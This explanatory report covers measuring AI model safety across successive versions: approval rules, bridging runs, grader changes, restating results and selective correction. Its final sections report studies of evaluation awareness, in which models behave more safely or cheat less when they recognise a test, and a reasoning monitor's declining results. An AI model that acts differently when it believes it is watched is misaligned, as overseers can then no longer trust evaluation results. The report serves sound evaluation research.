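Feng, Emerson and Simon tested the policies on simulated products with two endpoints, sensitivity and specificity, and a margin of 0.05 (five percentage points) on each. Reset and Baseline used a 5% significance level. BAC and BABR used a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 time points. The team ran each simulation 50 times.

One simulation was designed to produce bio-creep over 200 time points. Each proposed version was worse than the current one by half the margin (2.5 points) on one endpoint and better by a quarter of the margin (1.25 points) on the other, and the two endpoints switched roles with each proposal. Every two updates therefore lowered performance on both endpoints by 1.25 points.

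In another simulation of 100 time points, the proposals improved steadily for the first 15, then alternately declined and improved, changing direction every ten points. The table shows the highest average number of bad approvals in any window and the sensitivity of the version in use at the end. Specificity was almost identical.

| Policy | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
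|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |
| Blind | not shown | not shown | 15.00 | 71.1% |

Under gradual decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost about seven points on each endpoint. Its bad approval ratio reached 0.54, against a limit of 0.2 for BABR. Each proposal was acceptable relative to the version before it, so the losses came from applying Reset's rule correctly, not from faulty tests. The other policies approved only one or two updates and ended about a point below the original.

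### Why the first version is not enough

Baseline handled the gradual decline well but did worst of the four testing policies when the proposals' performance rose and fell. The first version had a sensitivity of about 70%. Once the product had improved well beyond that, almost any proposal could beat the first version, including one much worse than the version in use. Baseline approved about 43 versions, and the product's performance rose and fell with the proposals.

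The same thing could happen with a safety score. If early updates cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, a later update could quadruple the rate and only bring it back to 2%. The developer could truthfully report that its model was as safe as at launch, even though users had just lost all of the improvement.

Reset did slightly better than BAC and BABR in this simulation because it tests at a less strict level and so approves improvements sooner. It also had fewer chances to approve a worse version, because the acceptability rule requires a gain on some endpoint and so blocks a proposal that is worse on both. In the gradual-decline simulation, by contrast, proposals always offered a small gain in exchange for a larger loss. A developer who checks only that a new version is "not significantly worse" doesn't have the protection of this rule.

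These results favour comparing a new version with several earlier ones, including the best so far. But the best earlier score is partly luck. If 12 versions all fail on 2% of items, and the developer tests each on 1,000 items, the lowest measured rate will be about 1.3% on average, so a thirteenth version that also fails on 2% would seem to have got worse. The developer should therefore retest the best earlier version on fresh items alongside the new one.

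### Slower approval of good updates

Stricter rules delay improvements. In a simulation with 20 time points, each proposal was four points better than the current version on both endpoints. Sensitivity averaged over the whole period was 79.0% under Blind, 77.1% under Reset, 75.7% under BABR and 75.3% under BAC. The paper's text reports an average difference of 4% between the final versions under BABR and Reset, but its results table lists both at 80.2%. The table suggests that the stricter rules lowered average sensitivity by delaying improvements, without making the final version worse.

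When a manufacturer kept retraining the same model on more data, the delay also mattered less by the end. All the policies except Fixed finished with a sensitivity between 95% and 96%. A policy that rejected one small improvement could approve a larger one later.

BAC counts bad approvals only within the last W time points, because a budget that had to last forever would run down until hardly any update could pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that a partly manual process may achieve both goals, such as a comprehensive review by human experts every couple of years with an automatic rule in between.

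### When patients, data or labels change

The guarantees assume a stable population and representative data. Feng, Emerson and Simon tested what happens when these assumptions fail by simulating proposals that were worse than the current version on average, while the performance of every version rose and fell over time. BAC still worked when all versions rose and fell together, because their ranking stayed the same. When versions peaked at different times, BAC approved bad proposals at moments when they looked better than the current version. It ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the unchanged version under Fixed.

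The version of the paper published in *Biometrics* suggests that the manufacturer check for this problem by continuing to measure all its earlier proposals, including those it rejected, and seeing whether their ranking stays stable.

The rules also require reliable labels, the correct answers used to judge each version. These can take years to arrive. For example, the company GRAIL judged the cancer blood test it was developing by whether doctors diagnosed cancer within 30 months. Doctors may also act on a test result, which changes who gets a diagnosis and makes the test harder to evaluate.

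Two published commentaries raised practical difficulties with the approval policies. In *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software”*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agreed that the policies needed substantial extensions before anyone could know whether they were safe to use. They stood by their narrower finding that rules that appear harmless can allow bio-creep even when the population is stable and the data represent it.

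### Later extensions

Jean Feng has since worked on two of these limits. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) allows the population to change, as long as it doesn't change too much at once. Her method runs a range of approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have done well on recent data. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If each abstention counts as 0.10 of an error and the allowed margin is 0.02, the expected average loss over the whole period is at most 0.12, even if the manufacturer keeps proposing bad versions. A chatbot could abstain by passing a conversation to a person, but the method also needs correctly labelled data from current users at every step.

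The other extension avoids the cost of collecting new test data for each update. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, let a developer reuse the same hidden test but tell it only whether each version passed. This takes the Ladder's idea of releasing little information to its extreme. Even so, the developer could propose a different next version depending on each answer, so over 12 updates there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 versions it might test. A standard Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would require each to have a p-value below about 0.000012, which few good updates could achieve.

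The team makes the threshold less severe in two ways. When a version passes, its share of the error budget goes to later tests. The method also accounts for how similar successive versions are, since testing two nearly identical versions gives a developer little extra chance of passing by luck. In experiments, these methods controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

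### Applying the rules to language models

The acceptability rule was designed for products with a few endpoints. Requiring non-inferiority on all of 200 safety measures would block almost every update. Even an unchanged model with a 99% chance of passing each measure would pass all 200 only 13% of the time, if the results were independent. Raising that to 90% would take about 10,800 items per measure, or more than two million answers from each version, assuming a failure rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point.

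With 200 measures, the requirement to improve on at least one becomes almost meaningless, because an unchanged model would show about ten improvements by chance at a 5% significance level. An update could also decline by almost the full allowed margin on 199 measures and still qualify by improving on one. Developers would have to name a few critical measures in advance, set narrow margins for them, and specify which measures count for the improvement requirement. A margin of five percentage points makes sense for a sensitivity of 87%, but it would let a 2% failure rate more than triple.

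Choosing a reference version is also harder when an ability is new. Non-inferiority testing assumes a well-established standard, as *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out, but the first model that can control a web browser has no such standard. The first version with the ability has to be the baseline, and the developer needs separate evidence that this version is safe enough.

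Test sets also change, and a score from an old test can't serve as the reference for a new one. The developer has to keep the old model runnable and include it in bridging runs, which put old and new versions through the same test. But an old model can be too easy to beat. Attackers have had longer to find prompts that work on it, and Mitra's results for Gemma suggest that many of these prompts fail on other versions. A collection of known jailbreaks could therefore make every successor look safer than the original.

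Published comparisons of several versions show why a fixed reference is worth using. Fan and colleagues measured declines in Qwen that added up to about ten points on each safety test over two updates. In Xu and Wu's instruction tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.4, although the version in between had improved. Outside researchers made both comparisons.

OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Astra compare the new model with recent predecessors. The company's closest comparison with a fixed early version is the study by Williams and colleagues, which gives failure rates in real use for four successive models. The mix of conversations changed over that period, so a difference between the first and last models' rates may not be due to the models alone. Running the oldest and newest models on the same recent conversations would help show how much of the difference is due to the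 models.

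## Changed tests and graders, and how to restate earlier results

A new version can be compared with earlier ones only if they are all given the same test and scored by the same grader. Developers have good reasons to change both. Test items become too easy or end up in training data, better graders become available, and a company may decide that an answer it used to accept is a failure. Changing the test or the grading can change the reported failure rate even if the system stays the same, so a published series can show an improvement or a decline that never happened.

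### Separating the system from the test

Suppose the old version of a system failed 4% of a test. The developer then replaces the test, and the new version fails 3% of the new one. The published failure rate has fallen by one percentage point, but the two figures come from different tests. To check whether the system improved, the developer can do a bridging run, which means giving the new test to the old version too. If the old version fails only 1.5% of the new test, the failure rate on that test has doubled between versions.

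| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4% | 1.5% |
| New version | not run | 3% |

The apparent change is then the sum of two effects, in percentage points:

3 − 4 = (3 − 1.5) + (1.5 − 4) = 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.

The system effect is the difference between the two versions on the same test, here a rise of 1.5 points. The instrument effect is the difference between the two tests for the same version, here a fall of 2.5 points. The new test is so much easier that the reported failure rate falls, even though the rate doubles when both versions take the same test.

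If each test has 1,000 items, the 95% interval for the system effect is a decline of about 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the decline is probably real. The interval for the apparent gain runs from a 2.6-point improvement to a 0.6-point decline, so the published figures would have been weak evidence of improvement even if the two tests had been equally hard.

The developer should also run the new version on the old test. If it failed on 2% of the items there, it would look two points better than its predecessor on the old test and 1.5 points worse on the new one. Patches fitted to the old items could explain that. Comparing the versions on the old test would also change the split, giving a system effect of −2 and an instrument effect of +1. When the two splits disagree this much, the developer should publish all four figures.

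### A bridging run on real models

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, made a bridging run of this kind in January 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model should complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. Time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but changing the test causes the same problem. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used alternative.

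METR ran three models on all four combinations of tasks and software. For OpenAI's o3, the estimated horizons in minutes were:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 | 116 |
| New software | 78 | 119 |

The horizon rose by 25 minutes. If the software change is counted first, it lowers the horizon by 16 minutes and the new tasks raise it by 41. If the task change is counted first, the new tasks raise the horizon by 22 minutes and the software raises it by 3. Much of the difference between these two splits may be chance, because the estimates are very uncertain (the interval for the lowest one runs from 39 to 150 minutes). In both splits, the tasks mattered more than the software, as METR also concluded.

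After the change, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Progress since 2023 therefore looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165, although the two trends cover slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

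A developer that compares two tests by running one old version on both, and then adjusts all its earlier figures by the same amount, could get the trend wrong. It is safer to rerun several versions, including the first and the best so far.

### When the grader changes

A new grader can change the failure rate without any change to the test items. If a share f of the answers are real failures, and the grader catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share a of the safe answers, then

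reported failure rate = f × s + (1 − f) × a.

Suppose 3% of answers are real failures. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers gives a reported failure rate of 3.7%. Its replacement catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.5%. If real failures rise to 4% at the same time, the reported rate falls to 2.9%.

Many graders are language models, and their makers update them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tests models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The team kept the grading instructions fixed, replaced only the model, and compared its grades with those of human assessors on two collections from 2019 and 2020. They used two sets of instructions: UMBRELA, which asks for a grade directly, and EXAM, which has the model judge how well the passage answers a list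 of questions and derives the grade from those judgments.

The table shows how often the grader gave exactly the same grade as the human assessors before and after one upgrade.

| Instructions | Collection | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 2019 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| | 2020 | 60.3% | 38.7% |
| EXAM | 2019 | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| | 2020 | 50.4% | 51.4% |

The same upgrade made the grader much worse with one set of instructions and slightly better with the other, so nobody could have predicted its effect from the model's general ability.

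According to the paper, the upgrade lost 28.0% of the older grader's correct verdicts under UMBRELA. The true loss must be larger, because the number of correct verdicts fell by about 36%. The 28.0% figure makes sense as a share of all verdicts. In that case, the upgrade made nearly half of the correct verdicts wrong and corrected a much smaller number of wrong ones.

Upgrades that made a grader more accurate overall also made it get some verdicts wrong that it had previously got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the assessors more often than version 3.1 did, but under UMBRELA it got wrong 5.7% of the verdicts that version 3.1 had got right. Even for the small upgrade from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the figure was 2.3%. Random variation between runs does not explain these changes, because the rate of agreement varied by less than 0.1 percentage points when Yu and colleagues repeated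 the grading three times with each Gemini Flash model.

The team also looked for the reasons, using Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the cases and checking only 50 by hand. Under UMBRELA, the newer Gemini graders most often went wrong by giving too much weight to one aspect of the passage. Under EXAM, a third of the losses came from dismissing marginally relevant passages as irrelevant, and in 18% the final grade contradicted the model's reasoning.

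None of this concerns safety, and exact agreement is harder on a four-point scale than on a pass-or-fail one. Many of the spoiled verdicts might not have changed a pass into a failure. But when the reported failure rate is 3%, a grader that changes its verdict on even 1% of answers can hide or create a substantial trend. Yu and colleagues cite an example closer to safety. In a 2023 study, Pozzobon and colleagues found that updates to a commercial service for detecting toxic text changed earlier results and even the ranking of the models it had scored.

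Earlier results are easier to restate after a change of grader than after a change of test items, because no model has to answer anything again. If the developer has kept the old version's answers, it can run both graders on them to see how much they differ. To find out which grader is right, the developer needs a set of answers labelled by people, and it has to test every new grader on that set before using it.

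Another option is to keep the old grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company still used GPT-4o to grade a test for gender stereotypes, because earlier work had shown that its ratings were consistent with people's. Results stay comparable for as long as the grader remains available and unchanged, but it also continues to miss the kinds of problems it missed before.

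### How OpenAI replaced saturated tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its standard test for disallowed content had become saturated. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for that test and for a harder one, Production Benchmarks, made of long conversations that resemble real use. OpenAI also ran the previous models on the new test and announced that it would soon stop publishing results from the old one.

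Testing both GPT-5 and an earlier model on the old and new tests was good practice because it let readers compare the models on the same test. The new test was designed to be hard, so comparing GPT-5's score on it with the earlier model's score on the old test would have shown a large decline caused by the change of test.

The new test also showed declines. On the old test, OpenAI mentioned only slight differences between GPT-5's reasoning model and o3, and attributed them to chance. On the new test, GPT-5's faster model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and significantly better on requests for help with crime. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be low severity.

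OpenAI has since changed other tests in a similar way. For GPT-5.4, it replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one, in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and also ran the new test on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Resistance improved a lot from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a little more with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports scores for an August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model and its October successor on several tests that did not exist when the August version came out, including one for emotional reliance. Running new tests on older models in this way can extend the record of results back to earlier versions.

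OpenAI's way of reporting results for earlier models can hide a decline. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 cards both state that these figures come from the latest versions of the earlier models and may differ slightly from the values at launch. Suppose a model passed 96% of a test at launch and later slipped to 94%, and its successor passes 95%. The successor's card would show an improvement of one percentage point, although the earlier model was safer at launch. Printing the launch figure next to the new one would reveal the slip, or at least prompt readers to ask whether the model, the test or chance caused the difference.

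### When the old version is no longer available

A bridging run needs the old version, which the developer may have retired. Outsiders have less control over whether they can still run it. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only five documented snapshots that customers can keep requesting by name. An outsider who requests a model by an alias could unknowingly test a newer version instead of the old one. Models with published weights avoid this problem, which is why Mitra could still attack the first Gemma in 2026.

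The best time for a bridging run is before a model is retired. METR ran its new tasks on an early GPT-4 and on o1-preview while they were still available, even though its new software was not yet ready. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its old series, partly because some were no longer available. To cover the whole period since 2019, it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the new tasks had lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and might have done the same for GPT-3.5. METR marked the joined points on its chart and warned that it could not directly compare growth rates over the whole period.

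If the old version is no longer available, the developer can still compare the two versions on the items that both tests share. Suppose a new test of 1,000 items includes 400 from the old one. The old version failed 16 of these (4%). The new version fails 20 of them (5%) but only 10 of the 600 new items, so its overall failure rate is 3% even though it did slightly worse than the old version on the shared items. Four extra failures in 400 could easily be chance, so the shared set has to be large. It also has to be secret, because patches fitted to the shared items would make the new version look better than it is. Finally, the developer needs the old version's result on every item, not just its total.

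Item response models, which come from educational testing, use the same information more fully. They give each version a level of safety, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and assume that

probability of failure = 1/(1 + e^(θ − b)).

Common items, or versions that have taken both tests, put all the difficulties on one scale. The model can then estimate how a version would have done on a test it never took. In the first example, if all the items in a test are treated as equally hard, the old version's rates of 4% on the old test and 1.5% on the new one mean that the new test is easier by about 1.0 on this scale. The new version's 3% on the new test means that it is less safe than the old version by about 0.7, so it should have failed 7.8% of the time on the old test. Adding the system effect of 1.5 percentage points to the old 4% would instead give 5.5%. Because the estimate depends so much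 on the assumption, a developer that can still run the old version should do so and publish the measured rate.

The model assumes that an item that is hard for one version is comparatively hard for the others too, which can also be wrong in a way that matters for safety. Patches break this assumption because they make particular items easy for one version only. Jailbreaks like those Mitra found also break it, since most of them worked on one generation of Gemma and failed on the rest.

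METR's time horizons come from a closely related formula, except that METR sets each task's difficulty in advance from the time people need to complete it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a counterintuitive result from such a model. Replacing every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. With fewer failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. A developer that uses a statistical model to link tests should therefore try several models and report how much the results differ.

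### Which errors are large enough to correct

Developers will find many small errors in old results, and formally correcting all of them would be tedious. Accountants have long dealt with this problem with the concept of materiality. An error in a company's accounts is material if a reasonable person relying on them would probably have judged the company differently without the error.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates financial reporting by listed companies. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejects the rule of thumb that an error below 5% doesn't matter. A percentage can serve as a first step, but a small error may still be material, for example if it

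- masks a change in a trend
- turns a loss into a profit
- affects whether the company complies with a regulation
- concerns a part of the business that plays an important role.

Each of these has a counterpart in safety. If a company has promised to release only models that fail less than 2% of the time, reporting a failure rate of 1.9% instead of 2.1% is material. A small error in the overall rate is also material if it conceals a large error in the rate for self-harm. Under the bulletin, companies should also consider errors both separately and together, so two errors that cancel out may still be material.

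Errors that build up are harder to judge. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) discusses a company that overstates a debt by $20 more each year for five years. Under the method accountants call "rollover", which counts only the error that arose in the current year, the fifth year's error is $20. Under the "iron curtain" method, which counts the total error on the year-end balance sheet, it is $100.

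The same thing can happen to a safety record. Suppose an ageing grader misses one more failure per 1,000 answers every year. In the fifth year, the error is 1 by the yearly method and 5 by the cumulative one. A company that corrects only errors of 3 or more would never act under the yearly method, and its reported rate would drift further from the truth every year. Measuring from a fixed point solves this, as it does for small declines that each pass a comparison with the previous version.

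The cumulative method also has a weakness, because it checks only the present level and can miss an error in the change since last year. In the bulletin's other example, a company recorded $110 of sales too early last year and $50 too early this year. This year's closing balance is wrong by $50, but the year's sales are wrong by $60. Similarly, if a developer understated its old version's failure rate by 1.1 points and its new version's by 0.5, the new rate is off by 0.5 points and the change between versions by 0.6. The SEC staff therefore want companies to use both methods and to adjust the accounts if either shows a material error, though this is staff guidance and not a Commission rule.

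Correcting a long-running error all at once can make comparisons with earlier years misleading. If the developer with the ageing grader fixes it in the fifth year and leaves the earlier figures alone, the reported rate jumps by 4 per 1,000 even if the true rate has not changed, because the fourth year's figure still contains the error. Readers would conclude that the latest version was much less safe than the one before. The SEC staff's view is that a company should also correct the earlier years if the jump would be material, even if the error was immaterial in each of those years. The company can wait to do this until it next publishes those years' figures. AI developers could similarly leave minor corrections until the next system card.

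The comparison with accounting is limited because a sum of money is either right or wrong, whereas a failure rate is an estimate. If a rerun gives 2.3% instead of 2.0%, the difference may be due to an error in the earlier result or only to chance, and the developer has to find out which before correcting anything.

### The steps of a restatement

A restatement is a published correction or recalculation that keeps the old figures visible. For the example at the start of this section, it would go as follows:

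1. The developer records the trigger, here the replacement of the test. Other triggers are a new grader, a new definition of failure, or an error in the settings or the calculation.
2. It reruns the affected versions on the new test, or regrades their stored answers if only the grader or the definition changed.
3. It prints the old and new figures side by side, with the number of items and an interval for each. The old version's rate goes from 4% to 1.5%, next to the new version's 3%.
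4. It gives the reason and says whether the old figure was wrong or merely came from a different test.
5. It lists the claims that depended on the old figure. "Failures fell by a quarter" becomes "failures doubled". Any decision to release the new version on the strength of the first claim needs another look.
6. It dates the correction and adds a link to it in the original document, where people will continue to find the old figure.

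For the errors it discusses, the 2006 bulletin asks companies to disclose the nature and amount of each one, when and how it arose, and the fact that they had previously considered it immaterial. The last disclosure would also be useful in safety reports because it would show readers which errors a developer knew about and chose not to correct.

### Corrections that researchers and developers have published

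Mitra's study of Gemma comes close to following all six steps. Its first version counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. Many of those answers were harmless, so in November 2026 Mitra published a second version that counts only harmful ones. The judge had scored refusal and harm separately, so Mitra could calculate the success rate under both definitions from the same scores and print the two rates together. The old definition had overstated success by a factor of two to three on the models the attacks were designed for, and by a factor of six to sixteen when he replayed attacks on other generations.

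The order of the four generations did not change, but other claims did. The first version reported that attacks involving copyright always worked on every generation. The corrected rates are between 16% and 34%. Mitra also withdrew two findings of statistical significance, which had come from a programming error, and wrote that the results are weaker evidence of general improvement in Gemma 4 than he had first suggested. A note on the first page describes the changes.

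xAI, the developer of Grok, corrected an error with much less detail. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains that the company's test of harmful requests contains prompts in six languages, but that a mistake in the settings had limited earlier results to English. The new card gives results for all six languages, with Grok 4.1 answering 5% or 7% of harmful requests depending on whether it reasons first, and warns that these are not directly comparable with previous ones.

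xAI deserves credit for disclosing the error. But the card has no corrected figure for Grok 4, so readers can't tell whether the new model is safer. xAI could have rerun Grok 4 in all six languages, as it evidently could for other tests in the same card that list both models. A cheaper solution was to report Grok 4.1's results on the English prompts separately. These were common items, and the company already had the answers.

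In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it estimates time horizons. It fits a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR should have chosen the curve that best fit the results, but its program also penalised steep curves by maximising 10L − β², where L measures fit and β measures steepness. The fitted curves were therefore too shallow, which lengthened the estimated horizons of the strongest models and tended to shorten those of the weakest. Fixing this cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

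METR keeps its current estimates on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has a dated list of changes and still offers the original 2025 series. The entry for 3 March mentions the mistake but not its size. Seventeen days later, METR published the formula and a chart of old and new values for all models. Its estimates for recent models had risen in January because of the new tasks and fell in March because of the fix, so a horizon quoted without its date could be any of three figures for the same model.

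### The risk of selective correction

A developer that restates old results can bias them in its own favour even if every correction is accurate. Suppose ten published failure rates are each wrong by one percentage point, five too high and five too low, so that their average is correct. If the developer looks for errors only in results that seem disappointing, it will find and fix the five that are too high, and the average will then be half a point too low.

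The corrections described above don't fit that pattern. Mitra's removed his claims of significance, METR's reduced its most widely quoted figures, and Williams and colleagues corrected an error that had favoured their own method. These examples offer limited reassurance because they don't cover errors that developers noticed and left alone. Most also come from researchers who were not selling the models they tested.

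Such cases can be difficult to judge. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI updated a section of the GPT-5.4 card on whether a monitoring program can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. Results had become substantially worse on two of the tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. OpenAI read the answers behind the decline and concluded that much of it probably came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader. It said it would drop both tests from future cards until it had better versions.

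The explanation is detailed and may well be right. OpenAI published the poor results and admitted it could not rule out some other causes. But the card describes no similar review of the tests on which GPT-5.4 had improved, though a faulty grader could also have produced those gains. Dropping the tests also leaves a gap in the record where the last results were poor. OpenAI could instead have kept reporting the flawed tests, with a warning, until it had run old and new models on the replacements, as it did with its saturated content test in 2025.

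Never restating earlier results would prevent selective rewriting, but it would also leave known errors in place, including those that favor the developer. The developer can reduce the risk of selective rewriting while still correcting errors. It can decide in advance what will trigger a correction, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether a result is favorable. When it finds an error, it can also check every other result that used the same settings, grader or program, and publish what it finds.

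After its March correction, METR recalculated its estimates in about a dozen ways, since one mistake raises the suspicion of others. Most of the reasonable alternatives gave recent models shorter time horizons. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, for example, reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR published these results but kept its main figures, because the differences came from defensible choices rather than errors.

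## Models that recognise a safety test

Even a bridging run can give misleading results if the new version is better than the old one at recognising when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. A model that writes out its reasoning may remark that a request looks like a test and then answer as it would have otherwise, or it may behave differently without mentioning the test.

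An early sign that models can recognise tests came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus speculated during a text-retrieval task that someone had inserted material as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026). A year later, Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* (2025). All the models guessed "test" too often.

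### How better recognition changes a trend

Suppose that a model recognises a share a of the items in a safety test. It fails on a share t of those and on a share u of the items it takes for real use. The reported failure rate is then

R = a × t + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose t is 2% and u is 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model never mistakes a real request for a test, so its actual failure rate is 10%. If the old version recognises 20% of the test items, R is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. If the new version recognises 80%, R is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The reported rate has fallen by more than half, although the actual failure rate is still 10%.

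| | Test items recognised | Actual failure rate | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 10% | 8.4% |
| New version, unchanged in use | 80% | 10% | 3.6% |
| New version, worse in use | 80% | 15% | 4.6% |

The last row shows a hidden degradation in the strict sense. In this example, the failure rate in use could rise to 34% before the reported rate returned to 8.4%.

If both versions recognised 20% of the items, the test would understate both failure rates by 1.6 percentage points and the trend would still be right. The false improvement comes from the change in recognition between versions. A larger test doesn't fix this, and neither do fresh items if they are as easy to recognise as the old ones.

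### Growing recognition

Training a model to be more capable can make it recognise safety tests more often, even if the developer changes nothing else. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's abilities. During this stage, the share of answers to alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment-test environments.

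The model also wrote more about how its work might be graded or watched, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, because metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length barely changed.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognises a test in its internal activity as well as in its words. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a specific choice it made. According to the LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

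### Evidence that recognition makes models look safer

Most researchers have worried that models behave better when they recognise a test. Experiments at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, support this concern. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

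*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, found a difference in the same direction. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that it suspected a test, 24% of its attempts at hazardous tasks were unsafe, compared with 39% when it did not. The two other open-weight models also acted more safely when they voiced suspicion. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the most blatant hazards may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. Suspicion also did not always lead to refusal. In one attempt, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured the liquid.

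The effect of recognising a test can also change between versions. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran two versions of Claude on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
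| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

One sentence in the prompt doubled the apparent improvement. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it shows that counting how often models recognise a test isn't enough, because t and u in the formula above can change between versions, as well as a.

### Six models that did worse in the test

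Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite bias at OpenAI. They studied agents that come across a warning, restriction or obstacle partway through a long task. For each of six models, they compared how often it respected warnings in a test with how often it did so in comparable real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

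All six models behaved less safely in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's account of the study. They did so even though they wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

This is probably because many of them misjudged what the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting injected instructions, which are commands an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The success rate across all attempts was 46.1%. The mistake is understandable because a warning in a file or a tool's output can look much like an injected command, and ignoring those is normally the safe thing to do.

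These figures alone don't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures, because a confusing case could cause both. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose of the test raised success substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This may also help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at the test's purpose.

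A trend can therefore change because newer models guess the purpose better. Suppose every attempt involves one of the two guesses, and each guess produces the success rate found in the study. If the share of correct guesses rises from 40% to 80%, success in the test rises from 38.2% to 53.6%, even though the model acts on each guess as before. If a later model guesses wrong more often, the developer will see a regression that users may never encounter.

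The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the real warnings may have been easier to respect. It also covered only six models from one company, which is too few to show how common the pattern is. The experiment with stated purposes is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the match.

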